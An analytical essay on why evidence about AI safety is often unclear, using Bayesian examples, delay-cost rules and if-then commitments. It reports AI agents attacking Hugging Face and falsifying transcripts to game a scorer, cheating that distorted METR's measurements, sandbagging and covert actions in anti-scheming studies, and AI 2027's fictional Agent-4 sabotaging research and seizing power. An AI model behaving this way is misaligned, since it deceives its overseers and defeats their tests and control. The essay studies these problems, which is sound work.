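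Researchers can run most of this safely in simulated settings, on models that could not do serious harm, but the models may recognize the simulation. In the British tests, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were fake and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies. To avoid this, researchers can give a model a real opportunity with small stakes, such as a working payment account that holds a little of their own money, or servers that nobody else uses. But nobody can safely offer a highly capable model a real chance to take control, so researchers will always have to extrapolate to that case from other tests.

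Researchers can test such extrapolations. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) sets up a test with 17 models, each trained on narrow sets of harmful data. A forecasting system learns from the 12 weaker models how the resulting misbehavior spreads, then predicts how the 5 strongest will behave after training on harmful data that the system was not given. The simplest rival forecast is that a stronger model will go wrong wherever most of the weaker ones did. If elaborate forecasts cannot beat that rule, or if both do badly, developers have little basis for trusting that lessons from one generation of models will apply to the next.

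Before adding any new safety training to its latest leading model, a company could apply the previous model's corrections unchanged and give both models the same tests, including some not used in training. Companies usually change the model, the training and the tests together, so a better score could mean that the old fix held, that a new one worked or that the test became easier to pass. The extra run would need the same containment as any other internal test of a new model, and it would add days or weeks to a schedule that companies are already trying to shorten.

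## Why evidence about a system's safety is often unclear

Even a company that ran this comparison would have to interpret the scores. A model that rarely misbehaves in testing may be well aligned, or it may have recognised the test or learnt to hide the misbehaviour the testers were looking for.

### How much a test result should change anyone's mind

A test result is evidence about a model's safety only if safe and unsafe models would produce it at different rates. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the result should change our estimate of the model's safety. The numbers in the following example are invented.

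Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are deceptive, meaning that they hide aims their developers would reject, and the other 900 are harmless. Suppose also that 60% of the deceptive models and 20% of the harmless ones show a warning sign, such as giving a false account of what they did. The sign then appears in 240 models, 60 of them deceptive, so seeing it in a randomly chosen model raises the chance that the model is deceptive from 10% to 25%.

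Passing a test changes the estimate much less than failing one. Suppose 10% of 1,000 models are deceptive, and 80% of the deceptive models and 95% of the harmless ones pass. Of the 935 that pass, 80 are deceptive, so passing lowers the chance that a model is deceptive only from 10% to about 8.6%.

Repeating the test helps less than one might hope because the tests would probably share a weakness, like the ten safety studies in the earlier example. A model that recognizes one test as a test is likely to recognize the rest. If the tests were independent, fourteen clean results of this kind would bring the chance below 1%.

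Developers don't know the real percentages, since nobody has a large collection of naturally deceptive models to count. Someone who thought that half of harmless models showed the warning sign, perhaps because the models were careless, would raise their estimate that the model is deceptive from 10% to only about 12%. Two people can therefore agree on what a model did and on how suspicious they were beforehand, and still draw different conclusions.

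The starting estimate is also a judgement. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Paul Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year. Two months later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the one-year risk of a takeover looked more like 10% than 1%. Evidence slightly weaker than one warning sign in the illustration would be enough to raise an estimate from 4% to 10%. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled was published between the two statements and may explain part of the rise, but Christiano had warned that his figures were neither precise nor stable.

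### One behaviour, several motives

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that people can agree on most of the facts of an incident and still disagree about how alarming it was. Some of the hacking tasks OpenAI gave its agents were impossible, and many of the agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. Of the roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages, about 700 joined the attack.

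METR and Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI's offices for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they thought the scorer would check how they had got the answers. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

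Some agents had other reasons to join, such as finding answers to their own tasks or getting login credentials that the group could share. Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. In one of the worst cases the investigators found, an agent submitted a harmful code change with a misleading description.

Christiano sees nearly the whole course of a takeover attempt in the same events. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, similarly wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, Platformer reported.

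These readings are compatible, because METR's concerns what the agents wanted and Christiano's concerns what they would do to get it. In his September statement, which names no incident, Christiano argued that training agents to get as much reward as possible could motivate them to undermine human control, seek power and cover their tracks. An agent that cared only about its score could do all of this without wanting power for its own sake. So it is not very reassuring that the agents wanted only to understand a scorer.

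Mowshowitz thinks a stronger group of agents might stop once it had its score, which would be more reassuring. The incident leaves this open because the activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and nobody saw what the agents would have done with more time. The investigators do not know why so many runs ended together.

OpenAI could help distinguish between the motives by running the same agents on the same impossible tasks in a sealed copy of the environment and giving them the scorer's code at the start. Agents that wanted only to understand the scorer should then have little reason to attack anything, so if they kept collecting access they did not need, that would support the more alarming reading.

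The evidence also had gaps. OpenAI limited the investigators to a range of dates that excluded the agents' use of similar message boards in training since May. Agents had falsified parts of more than 7% of the transcripts, though every case the investigators saw was a small and easily noticed trial. The agents seem to have done this to fool the automatic scorer, but falsified records can also mislead human investigators.

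The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. One of the models they used was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had accounted for roughly 5% of the activity in the attack. According to Platformer, the investigators could not rule out that Sol lied to them, and were not confident that they would have noticed. They also made mistakes of their own. Until their third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent, usually the one that had organised much of the cheating.

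A more capable system might create this kind of confusion deliberately. Christiano told a Toronto audience that if a government tried to shut down an AI system, the system could make it hard for the public to tell whether AI, the government or a technology company was causing the trouble (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

Fast progress makes motives harder to establish because investigations take time. METR wants independent researchers to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. GPT-6 Astra followed GPT-5.6 Sol within two months, so a model's successor might already be in use by the time researchers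 can fully explain the model's behaviour.

Later incidents may also leave less evidence. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. If the next group of agents falsified its records successfully, people might be unable to reconstruct what it had done.

### Tests that stop measuring

Cheating also interferes with measuring a model's ability, which should be easier to measure than its motives. METR measures ability by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way, and Sol's measured time horizon depended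 heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| As successes | over 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, according to R&D World. The top of the confidence interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

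An invented example shows how much the scoring rule matters. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 30% of the time, and tasks of that length are beyond its horizon. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80%, and they are well within it. If the evaluators discard the five attempts that involved cheating, the rate is 60%, based on half as much data.

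Each rule depends on an assumption that the test cannot check. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly. Counting it as success treats finding a loophole as equivalent to doing the work. Leaving out the tasks where the model cheated assumes that it was about as likely to succeed on them as on the others. This was a particular problem with Sol, because some of the tasks METR had to discard were among the most informative, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains.

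METR's usual rule suits someone who wants to know what work a model can do properly. Under that rule, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. But 11.3 hours may be too low for someone worried about loss of control, who cares about what a model can achieve when it ignores the rules. The figure could also be too high as a measure of honest work, because any cheating METR missed would have counted as success.

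The choice of rule could decide whether a model triggers stronger safeguards. If a company had set a capability threshold at 40 hours, Sol would have been below it under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two. Evaluators can fix the rule in advance so that nobody can choose the convenient figure afterwards, and METR had a standard rule. But METR was right to publish the other two results as well, because the standard rule alone would have produced a precise-looking number that METR did not trust.

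Tests also become outdated as models improve. The longest of METR's tasks take about a day, so an estimate of 71 hours extrapolates far beyond them even without cheating. Longer tasks are slow to build, because evaluators need to know how long they take people, and a single attempt at a 70-hour task takes nearly two working weeks. If models' time horizons double every four months, a new set of tasks eight times as long as current models can manage would be useful for a year. If progress became twice as fast, evaluators would have only six months to produce the next set.

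### Models that notice tests

Testers can catch a model that cheats if they look closely at what it did. They have much less to find when a model behaves well because it knows it is being tested. According to Gibbs, Christiano said in Toronto that models can become aware that they are being tested and are already adjusting their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of this problem by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Because scheming is hard to observe, the researchers looked instead for "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. In one scenario, a model learns that its developers will not deploy it if it scores above 50% on a set of chemistry questions, and the researchers check whether it gets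 some wrong on purpose.

Researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason before acting about a written set of rules against deceiving people. Across 26 evaluations that differed substantially from the training and covered more than 180 scenarios, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

A thirtyfold improvement on unfamiliar tests would normally be excellent evidence that a correction had worked, but the models often remarked in their written reasoning that they seemed to be in a test. When the researchers intervened in that reasoning to vary how aware the models were of being tested, the models took fewer covert actions the more aware they were. The researchers therefore could not rule out that awareness accounted for some of the improvement.

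The improvement in the scores does not show how much of it came from the model recognising tests. Suppose a model takes covert actions 13% of the time when it believes a situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If training only taught it to recognise 97% of tests, its measured rate would fall to 0.4%, but its behaviour in real use would not change. The study does not claim anything this extreme, but a developer who saw only the rates before and after training could not rule it out.

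Good behaviour is less informative when a model recognises that it is being tested. Recognition is not itself a sign of deception, since a harmless model may also notice an implausible scenario. In the earlier illustration, if recognition raised the share of deceptive models that passed from 80% to 95%, they would pass as often as harmless ones. Passing would then leave the chance of deception at 10%, however many times the testers repeated the test.

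A model that always suspected it was being tested, even in real use, might always behave well. But this would protect people only while the model remained unsure, and the situations where it could be most confident that it wasn't being tested might include the most dangerous ones.

Researchers could make tests harder to recognise by building scenarios from records of real use, though Astra sometimes seemed to recognise even OpenAI's replayed coding tasks as tests. The Apollo study's method also won't work indefinitely, because it depends on models writing down that they suspect a test, and Astra writes down less of its reasoning.

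Rapid progress would leave testers less time to make their scenarios convincing to each new model. Christiano described AI going from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. If testers spent those months improving a scenario for one generation, the next might already be able to recognize it as a test by the time they finished.

### Training away the warning sign

When OpenAI announced the results of the Apollo study, it warned that trying to train scheming out of a model could teach it to scheme more carefully. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023), by Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had described how this might mislead a whole industry.

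His essay imagines that companies start to use AI systems widely and catch some of them deceiving people or breaking rules. The companies treat this like any other fault and train the systems not to do it, and the number of incidents falls. The systems may have learnt to behave well, or they may have learnt not to misbehave when they are likely to be caught. Both explanations predict the fall, but the companies have strong commercial reasons to believe the first. People who go on worrying seem to have been wrong, so companies give their systems more power until it is too late to correct the systems.

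The story is more persuasive because it does not depend on anyone being reckless. It is not evidence of how often training has this effect, but OpenAI's experiment with penalties on a model's written reasoning showed that it can happen.

Training against a warning sign can make its absence less informative. In the earlier illustration, a model that was not trained against the sign and does not show it has a 5.3% chance of being deceptive. Training might make the sign rare, so that only 5% of deceptive models and 2% of harmless ones still show it, without making any model less deceptive. A model without the sign would then have a 9.7% chance of being deceptive, barely below the original 10%.

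A developer who saw the sign before training against it is in a worse position. The chance of deception was 25% when the sign appeared. Once the sign has gone, the chance is still about 24% if the training merely hid it, or about 12% if the training also removed the deception from half of the deceptive models. The developer has to guess which is true, because the two cases look the same.

Companies can't leave the faults uncorrected, because nobody wants a product that lies to its customers. They can train against some signs and reserve others for monitoring, as the OpenAI researchers recommended for written reasoning. This works only if the company doesn't use the reserved signs to choose between versions of a model. Suppose it trains ten deceptive versions, each with an independent 80% chance of passing a reserved test, and releases one that passes. At least one is almost certain to pass,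 so passing is almost no evidence that the released version is honest, even though no version was trained on the test.

Developers are more likely to make this mistake when they are rushed. Training against a visible sign is usually quicker than finding out why it appeared, and the temptation to use a reserved test is strongest when a release is late and one version seems to pass. A developer who finds the cause can check whether it is gone, but if the next model is already in training, there may only be time to check whether the sign is gone.

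### Planting flaws to measure the investigators

Developers could replace the invented percentages in the illustration with measured ones by testing their methods on models with known faults. One team secretly trains a flaw into a model, and another team investigates without knowing what the flaw is. The first team can then count how often the investigators find the flaw. If it also hands over some models with no planted flaw, it can count false alarms.

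Anthropic ran an exercise of this kind for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the automatic raters that companies use in training, for example by adding chocolate to unsuitable recipes because the raters supposedly liked it. The model also learnt to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model. The three that could examine its internals and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only send it requests and read its answers, did not.

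This is useful evidence for the dispute about outside evaluators because it suggests that access matters a great deal. It makes Amodei's plan to give evaluators the same access as employees look more valuable than testing a finished model from outside. But four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, since three successes in four attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 99%.

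AI investigators make many more attempts possible. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic reported that an AI agent working alone found the hidden aim in 13% of its attempts. Combining the findings of many agents working in parallel raised the rate to 42%.

The table shows how much these rates matter, starting from the same 10% chance that a model is deceptive. It compares the three teams' 75%, treated as if it were reliable, with a hypothetical rate of 95%. It also uses an invented figure of 10% for how often investigators wrongly report a flaw in a harmless model.

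| How often investigators find a real flaw | Chance of deception if they find nothing | Chance of deception if they report a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 9.7% | 13% |
| 42% | 6.7% | 32% |
| 75% | 3.0% | 45% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 51% |

A clean report from the weakest investigators barely lowers the chance that a model is deceptive, while one from the strongest cuts it to about a sixteenth of what it was. When investigators report a flaw, their rate of false alarms matters just as much. Even in the last row, a model reported as flawed is about as likely to be harmless as deceptive. If investigators wrongly accused only 1% of harmless models, the chance that an accused model is deceptive would rise from 51% to 91%.

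Tests for deliberate underperformance can raise false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere trained some models to underperform deliberately, and another team could not reliably identify them. Briefly training the suspect models on a correct answer restored the full ability of the underperforming ones, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

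Success rates from exercises with planted flaws are probably too high as estimates of how often an ordinary safety review would find a real fault, and more attempts would not correct this. A flaw that researchers train in deliberately may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, and investigators usually know that there may be something to look for. Researchers could reduce this bias by planting flaws in several ways, including through training that rewards cheating, and by mixing the altered models into a company's routine reviews without telling the reviewers.

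The same exercises could measure the other problems. Researchers could plant an aim, train away its visible signs, and measure how far the investigators' success rate fell. They could also teach a model with a planted aim to recognise tests, and measure the fall again. Outsiders could then check a company's assurances against these success rates, provided the company published them and did not remove them, as Anthropic removed much of METR's evidence about Anthropic's research.

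Measurements of how often investigators find planted flaws go out of date as models improve. To repeat them on a new model, a company has to plant flaws in it, which takes more training runs, and then give people or AI agents time to look for them. If it relies on the previous generation's rate instead, it assumes that stronger models hide their flaws no better than weaker ones did.

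## How to decide when the evidence is unclear and mistakes are irreversible

Developers usually have to decide what to do with a new model before anyone has measured how well investigators can find hidden flaws in it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from April 2025, describes such a decision. In the story, 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 do most of the research at OpenBrain, the leading American AI company, and make about a year's progress in AI methods every week. In October 2027, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4.

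The safety team has found that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks. Noise ought to make a model worse, so Agent-4 may have been sabotaging that work. Detectors that read the model's internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated tasks, but these detectors are prone to false alarms. Finally, the team has deliberately built misaligned models, which stayed misaligned through OpenBrain's training without anyone being able to tell.

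In the earlier illustration, one warning sign raised the chance that a model was deceptive from 10% to 25%. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise it to 50%, but one with the same innocent cause as the first would add nothing. The experiment with misaligned models shows only that good test results are weak evidence in Agent-4's favour, so it does not raise the figure. With these invented rates, committee members could reasonably put the chance anywhere between 25% and 50%.

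The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have its weaker predecessor design a more transparent system. Opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the Chinese rival, is only two months behind. They think America would lose its lead in a slowdown unless the government attacked the Chinese project or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. If OpenBrain continues, though, Agent-4 will design its own successor while running the company's cybersecurity. As a compromise, the chief executive suggests giving Agent-4 more safety training and closer monitoring while research continues at almost full speed.

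*AI 2027* then splits into two endings. The committee votes 6–4 in both, but two members change sides, which reverses the decision. In one ending, the committee votes to continue, and quick retraining makes the warning signs go away. Agent-4 becomes more careful and builds a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own interests. Agent-5 works out what evidence would make the committee stop and ensures that none appears. A later system kills almost everyone in 2030.

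In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running but locks the shared memory its copies use to coordinate. Dozens of outside experts join the safety team. The team isolates saved copies of the model from previous weeks and asks each the same questions about its research. The copies contradict one another, the team catches them lying, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. Its safer replacement speeds up research 20-fold instead of 70-fold, and DeepCent narrows the gap.

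AI 2027 favors the decision to slow down, though it does not recommend everything that follows from it. The endings cannot show that the decision was right on the evidence, because the scenario stipulates that Agent-4 is misaligned. A third ending, in which Agent-4 was harmless and the delay gave a rival the lead, would fit everything the committee knew. The compromise offers a more useful lesson. It seemed to require little sacrifice, but the retraining destroyed evidence and left the committee with fewer warning signs at its next meeting. In the other ending, the saved copies gave the committee much better evidence than it had at the start.

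### The evidence dilemma

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), calls this problem the "evidence dilemma", a term the first edition used in January 2025. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks takes time to collect and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage.

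More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues argue that the dilemma is most severe where scientific understanding is weakest. For example, there is now good evidence about harm from AI-generated media, but the evidence about future systems comes from models, laboratory studies and theory. The report also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. Waiting for better test results may therefore not resolve the dilemma.

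Policymakers have a good reason to act early when a rule is easy to repeal, because they can undo a bad rule but not a catastrophe. The argument is weaker for precautions that are hard to reverse. A company that gives up its lead may never regain it, and an agency created to enforce a mistaken rule may have reasons to keep the rule. Even so, a mistaken precaution would do far less lasting harm than a loss of human control.

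Companies also have options between releasing a model as is and halting. In 2025, several developers had no proof that their new models would help novices make biological weapons but could not rule it out, so they released them with additional safeguards. Adding safeguards whenever a danger cannot be ruled out is sensible if the safeguards impose little burden. For almost any powerful model, though, developers would be unable to rule out that it is hiding its aims.

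### When a delay is worth its cost

A simple rule shows what the decision depends on. Suppose that *p* is the chance that a model is dangerous, *L* is the loss if it is, *k* is the share of the risk that a delay would remove, and *C* is the cost of the delay. The delay is worth its cost if

p × k × L > C

Suppose a delay removes a tenth of the risk, so k is 0.1. If a warning sign has raised p to 25%, the delay is worthwhile when L is more than 40 times C. If the model has passed its test and p is only 8.6%, L has to be more than about 117 times C. The table shows the expected benefit of the delay for three sizes of loss.

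| Loss if the model is dangerous | Benefit of delay after a warning sign (p = 25%) | Benefit of delay after a clean test (p = 8.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20C | 0.5C | 0.2C |
| 60C | 1.5C | 0.5C |
| 1,000C | 25C | 8.6C |

The test result changes the decision only in the middle row. Whatever the result, the company should go ahead when the loss is 20 times the cost and delay when it is 1,000 times the cost. People who think AI could kill everyone usually assume a loss far larger than 1,000 times the cost. For them, the tests that developers can run today would rarely change the decision, which helps explain why more test results have not brought the two sides closer.

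The rule also gives little help in deciding when to stop delaying. Suppose the loss would be 1,000 times as bad as a three-month delay, and each delay removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Starting from a 25% risk, the company should delay 31 times, which takes nearly eight years. In practice, the company might never stop delaying, because it cannot measure the risk and so would not see it falling. Its committee would have the same evidence and the same 25% estimate at every meeting, and would reach the same decision.

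A large L would justify a long delay even if k were tiny, but if k were zero, a delay would do nothing to reduce the risk and no loss could justify it. So critics of a delay can accept that the danger is enormous and still question whether a delay would reduce it.

So far the harm from delay has been small compared with the loss. OpenBrain's leaders would disagree, because they believe that whoever leads in AI will control the future. Suppose they are right, and that falling behind would be as bad as an AI takeover. If the delay raises the chance of falling behind by *d*, its expected harm is d × L. L is then on both sides of the rule and cancels out, so the delay is worthwhile only if p × k is greater than d. If p is 25% and k is 0.1, the delay is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of falling behind by less than 2.5 percentage points. If p is 8.6%, the limit is 0.86 points.

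When both dangers are equally bad, the decision depends heavily on the evidence about the model and not on the size of the catastrophe. But the leaders' assumption exaggerates the value of the lead. A lead is worth having only if the company can control its own model, and the leaders' own evidence implies at least a one-in-four chance that OpenBrain cannot. Falling behind may also be much less bad than a takeover. If it were a tenth as bad, the company could accept an increase of up to 25 percentage points in the chance of falling behind.

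The size of *d* depends on how close the rivals are. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario on the AI Futures blog, imagines two strong competitors one month behind OpenBrain, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. A company with a two-month lead would still be ahead after a six-week pause, but a company with a one-month lead would not. Close competition is therefore a reason for one company not to delay alone, and for shared rules like those Amodei wants.

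### How much evidence to demand

Some people want governments to wait for stronger evidence before restricting AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several of them. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed an AI safety bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep the existing rules until they understand what risks AI poses beyond those of other computer systems. Seventeen researchers argued that policymakers should have strong evidence of the risk before choosing "highly committal" policies.

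Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but they argue that a very high standard of evidence favours inaction and can make good evidence harder to get. Companies control much of the relevant information and disclose it selectively. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company never published a report explaining what had gone wrong. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and many researchers have worked for large technology companies or received money from them.

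Past success can mislead people too. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. If a shuttle had a one-in-ten chance of failing on each flight, it would still complete nine flights 39% of the time. A company that has released nine models without disaster has similarly weak evidence that the tenth is safe, and the evidence is even weaker if the tenth is much more capable.

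Casper and colleagues compare the demand for more evidence with earlier campaigns by the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Both examples show how doubt can serve an industry, but in both the danger turned out to be real. A fair comparison would also include warnings that came to nothing. Five of the seventeen researchers had industry ties that their article did not list, which is a reason to read it carefully but does not make its argument wrong.

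The delay rule may help settle part of this dispute, because the evidence a measure needs should depend on what the measure costs. Suppose L is 100 times the cost of a halt, and the halt would remove a tenth of the risk. The halt is worthwhile if p is above 10%. A reporting requirement that cost a hundredth as much and removed only 1% of the risk would be worthwhile if p were above 1%. Casper and colleagues want governments to start with such measures, and they list 15 policy goals that would help people find and study AI risks. Governments could do this and still demand strong evidence for a halt. Newsom and Casado would find it harder to object to a reporting rule on the ground that the danger is unproven, since the rule is meant to help find out whether the danger is real.

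But reporting is only useful if somebody acts on the reports. In *AI 2027*, the safety team keeps writing urgent memos that the company ignores. A government could also keep collecting evidence instead of making a decision.

### The cost of false alarms

People who want strong evidence are right that false alarms do harm. A delay can keep a useful medical tool from patients, and a hasty rule may protect nobody. False alarms also make people less willing to listen to later warnings. In the *AI 2027* ending where the committee votes to continue, the public ignores warnings about Agent-5 because earlier fears about bioweapons, disinformation and stock market crashes had not come true. OpenBrain had already stopped paying attention to its AI lie detectors because they raised so many false alarms.

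Even well-judged warnings will often be wrong. In the earlier illustration, three quarters of the models that showed the warning sign were harmless. If safety researchers raised the alarm each time, there would be a 32% chance that the first four alarms were all false. After four false alarms, the researchers would probably have lost much of their credibility, although they had interpreted the evidence correctly every time.

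Researchers can protect their credibility by claiming no more than the evidence supports. If they announce that a model is dangerous and it turns out to be harmless, they were wrong. But if they say each time that there is a one-in-four chance of danger and that they need two weeks to check, it is unsurprising for three models in a row to turn out harmless. Headlines may leave out the probability, but a committee that has seen it in writing has less excuse to ignore the next warning because of one harmless result.

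It may also be hard to tell whether an alarm was false. If a company retrains a suspicious model and nothing bad happens, the model may have been harmless, the retraining may have worked, or the model may be waiting for a better opportunity. People will probably choose the explanation that fits what they already believed.

### Many decisions in quick succession

So far a committee has had one model to consider, but MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect it to face many hard decisions at about the same time. They argue that AI able to do research could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. Governments would have to deal with new weapons, the possibility that a small group uses AI to seize power, the moral status of digital minds and claims to resources in space. Many of these choices would be hard to reverse, and there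 would be little time for what they call "slow trial and error".

They illustrate this by imagining the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to choose his response to the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made in 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

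Most people and institutions would not speed up along with technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century in which technology advanced normally but everyone was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. They also point out that when the US was approving a Covid vaccine, a key advisory meeting took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. The regulator has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings, which may partly explain the delay.

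A committee like OpenBrain's would soon run out of time. Suppose a company produces four new models a year and the committee needs ten days to consider each one, or 40 days a year in total. If the company produced models ten times as often, the committee would need 400 days a year, so it would have to decide faster, ignore some models or make the company wait. The delay rule leaves this out because it treats each decision as though the committee had nothing else to do.

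AI advisers could help the committee read and compare evidence more quickly. But their advice is least useful for deciding whether to trust the AI that gives it. In *AI 2027*, government officials find Agent-5's advice excellent and come to rely on it, and Agent-5 uses their trust to gain power. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advice could help significantly, but they expect human thinking and institutional schedules to limit how fast people can make good decisions.

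Their main proposal is to do as much as possible beforehand. They suggest designing new institutions early, building tools that improve collective decisions, and removing bureaucratic obstacles to using AI in government. They also want more officials to understand the possibility of an intelligence explosion, so that those officials need less time to catch up in a crisis. These preparations are useful even if progress turns out to be slow. But people cannot prepare for every decision, and some of the most important ones may concern technologies nobody has yet imagined.

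### Commitments fixed in advance

Companies can also make some of the decisions beforehand. In an if-then commitment, a developer states a condition, usually a capability threshold, and what it will do if the condition is met. For example, it might promise that if its tests show that a model can plan and carry out a serious cyberattack alone, it will not release the model until outside experts have failed to break its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models. Most such measures are voluntary, though a few governments have begun to turn some of them into law.

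People who disagree about the risk can still agree on a conditional commitment. Someone who thinks the dangerous ability will never appear can accept a strict promise because they expect it never to take effect, while someone who thinks the ability will appear next year gets a plan for it. The company also chooses its response before it has a finished model to sell and a rival about to release one. During rapid progress, the commitment saves time because the committee only has to establish whether the condition has been met.

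But it can be very hard to tell whether a condition for stopping has been met. If OpenBrain had promised to stop using any misaligned model, its committee would have had the same argument about whether Agent-4 was misaligned. Even a condition about capabilities can be hard to check, as METR's three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon showed, and a model might deliberately underperform to stay below the threshold.

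Fast progress can leave too little time between the warning and the danger. Suppose a company sets its threshold so that models should cross it a year before they become dangerous, and the promised safeguards take six months to build. At twice the old pace of progress, the year shrinks to six months, which leaves no margin for delay. At three times the old pace, the models become dangerous two months before the safeguards are ready. A company can avoid this by setting the threshold lower, but then it faces the evidence dilemma again, because it has to build the safeguards sooner and on weaker evidence.

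A company can withdraw a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive, which is when the promise matters. Legislation or outside evaluators would make withdrawal harder. But a promise that nobody can change is also dangerous, because the company made it before understanding the systems it covers. A sensible compromise would let a company tighten its own thresholds at any time but require an outside body's approval to loosen them.

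When evidence about a model's motives is unclear, companies could commit to an investigation instead of a halt. OpenBrain could have promised that if two different methods suggested a model was hiding something, it would restrict the model and investigate for a fixed period before any retraining. Two methods did flag Agent-4, so the committee could have acted without agreeing that it was misaligned. The investigation would also have been much less disruptive than shutting Agent-4 down, and so easier to justify on weak evidence.

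### Making a delay informative

A delay is worth much more if it is used to investigate the model. Suppose a two-week investigation flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, and the company stops using any flagged model. The investigation then removes 80% of the risk, so k is 0.8 instead of 0.1. For a model with a 25% chance of being dangerous, the delay is worthwhile if L is more than five times C, compared with 40 times before.

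The company can also use it to decide when to stop. A clean result lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to 6.9%, so a second round can remove less risk. The table assumes that mistakes are independent between rounds and that every earlier round was clean.

| Round | Chance that the model is dangerous beforehand | Loss above which the round is worth its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 5C |
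| 2 | 6.9% | 18C |
| 3 | 1.6% | 77C |
| 4 | 0.36% | 343C |
| 5 | 0.08% | 1,539C |

With a loss of 1,000C, the company would investigate four times and then go ahead, compared with 31 rounds when the delays were uninformative. The calculation leaves out the loss from abandoning a harmless model, and there is a 7.5% chance of that in the first round. A company would also have to use a different method each time for the rounds to be even roughly independent.

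The investigation in *AI 2027* suggests a method that might be useful. The team questioned copies of Agent-4 that could not communicate, because honest copies should agree about research they had all done, while lying copies would struggle to invent the same story. Honest copies can also make mistakes, so a real team would need to ask the same questions of copies of a model it trusted and see how often their answers differed. It would also need to have saved copies of the model under investigation regularly, before anyone suspected a problem, and kept them out of any retraining.

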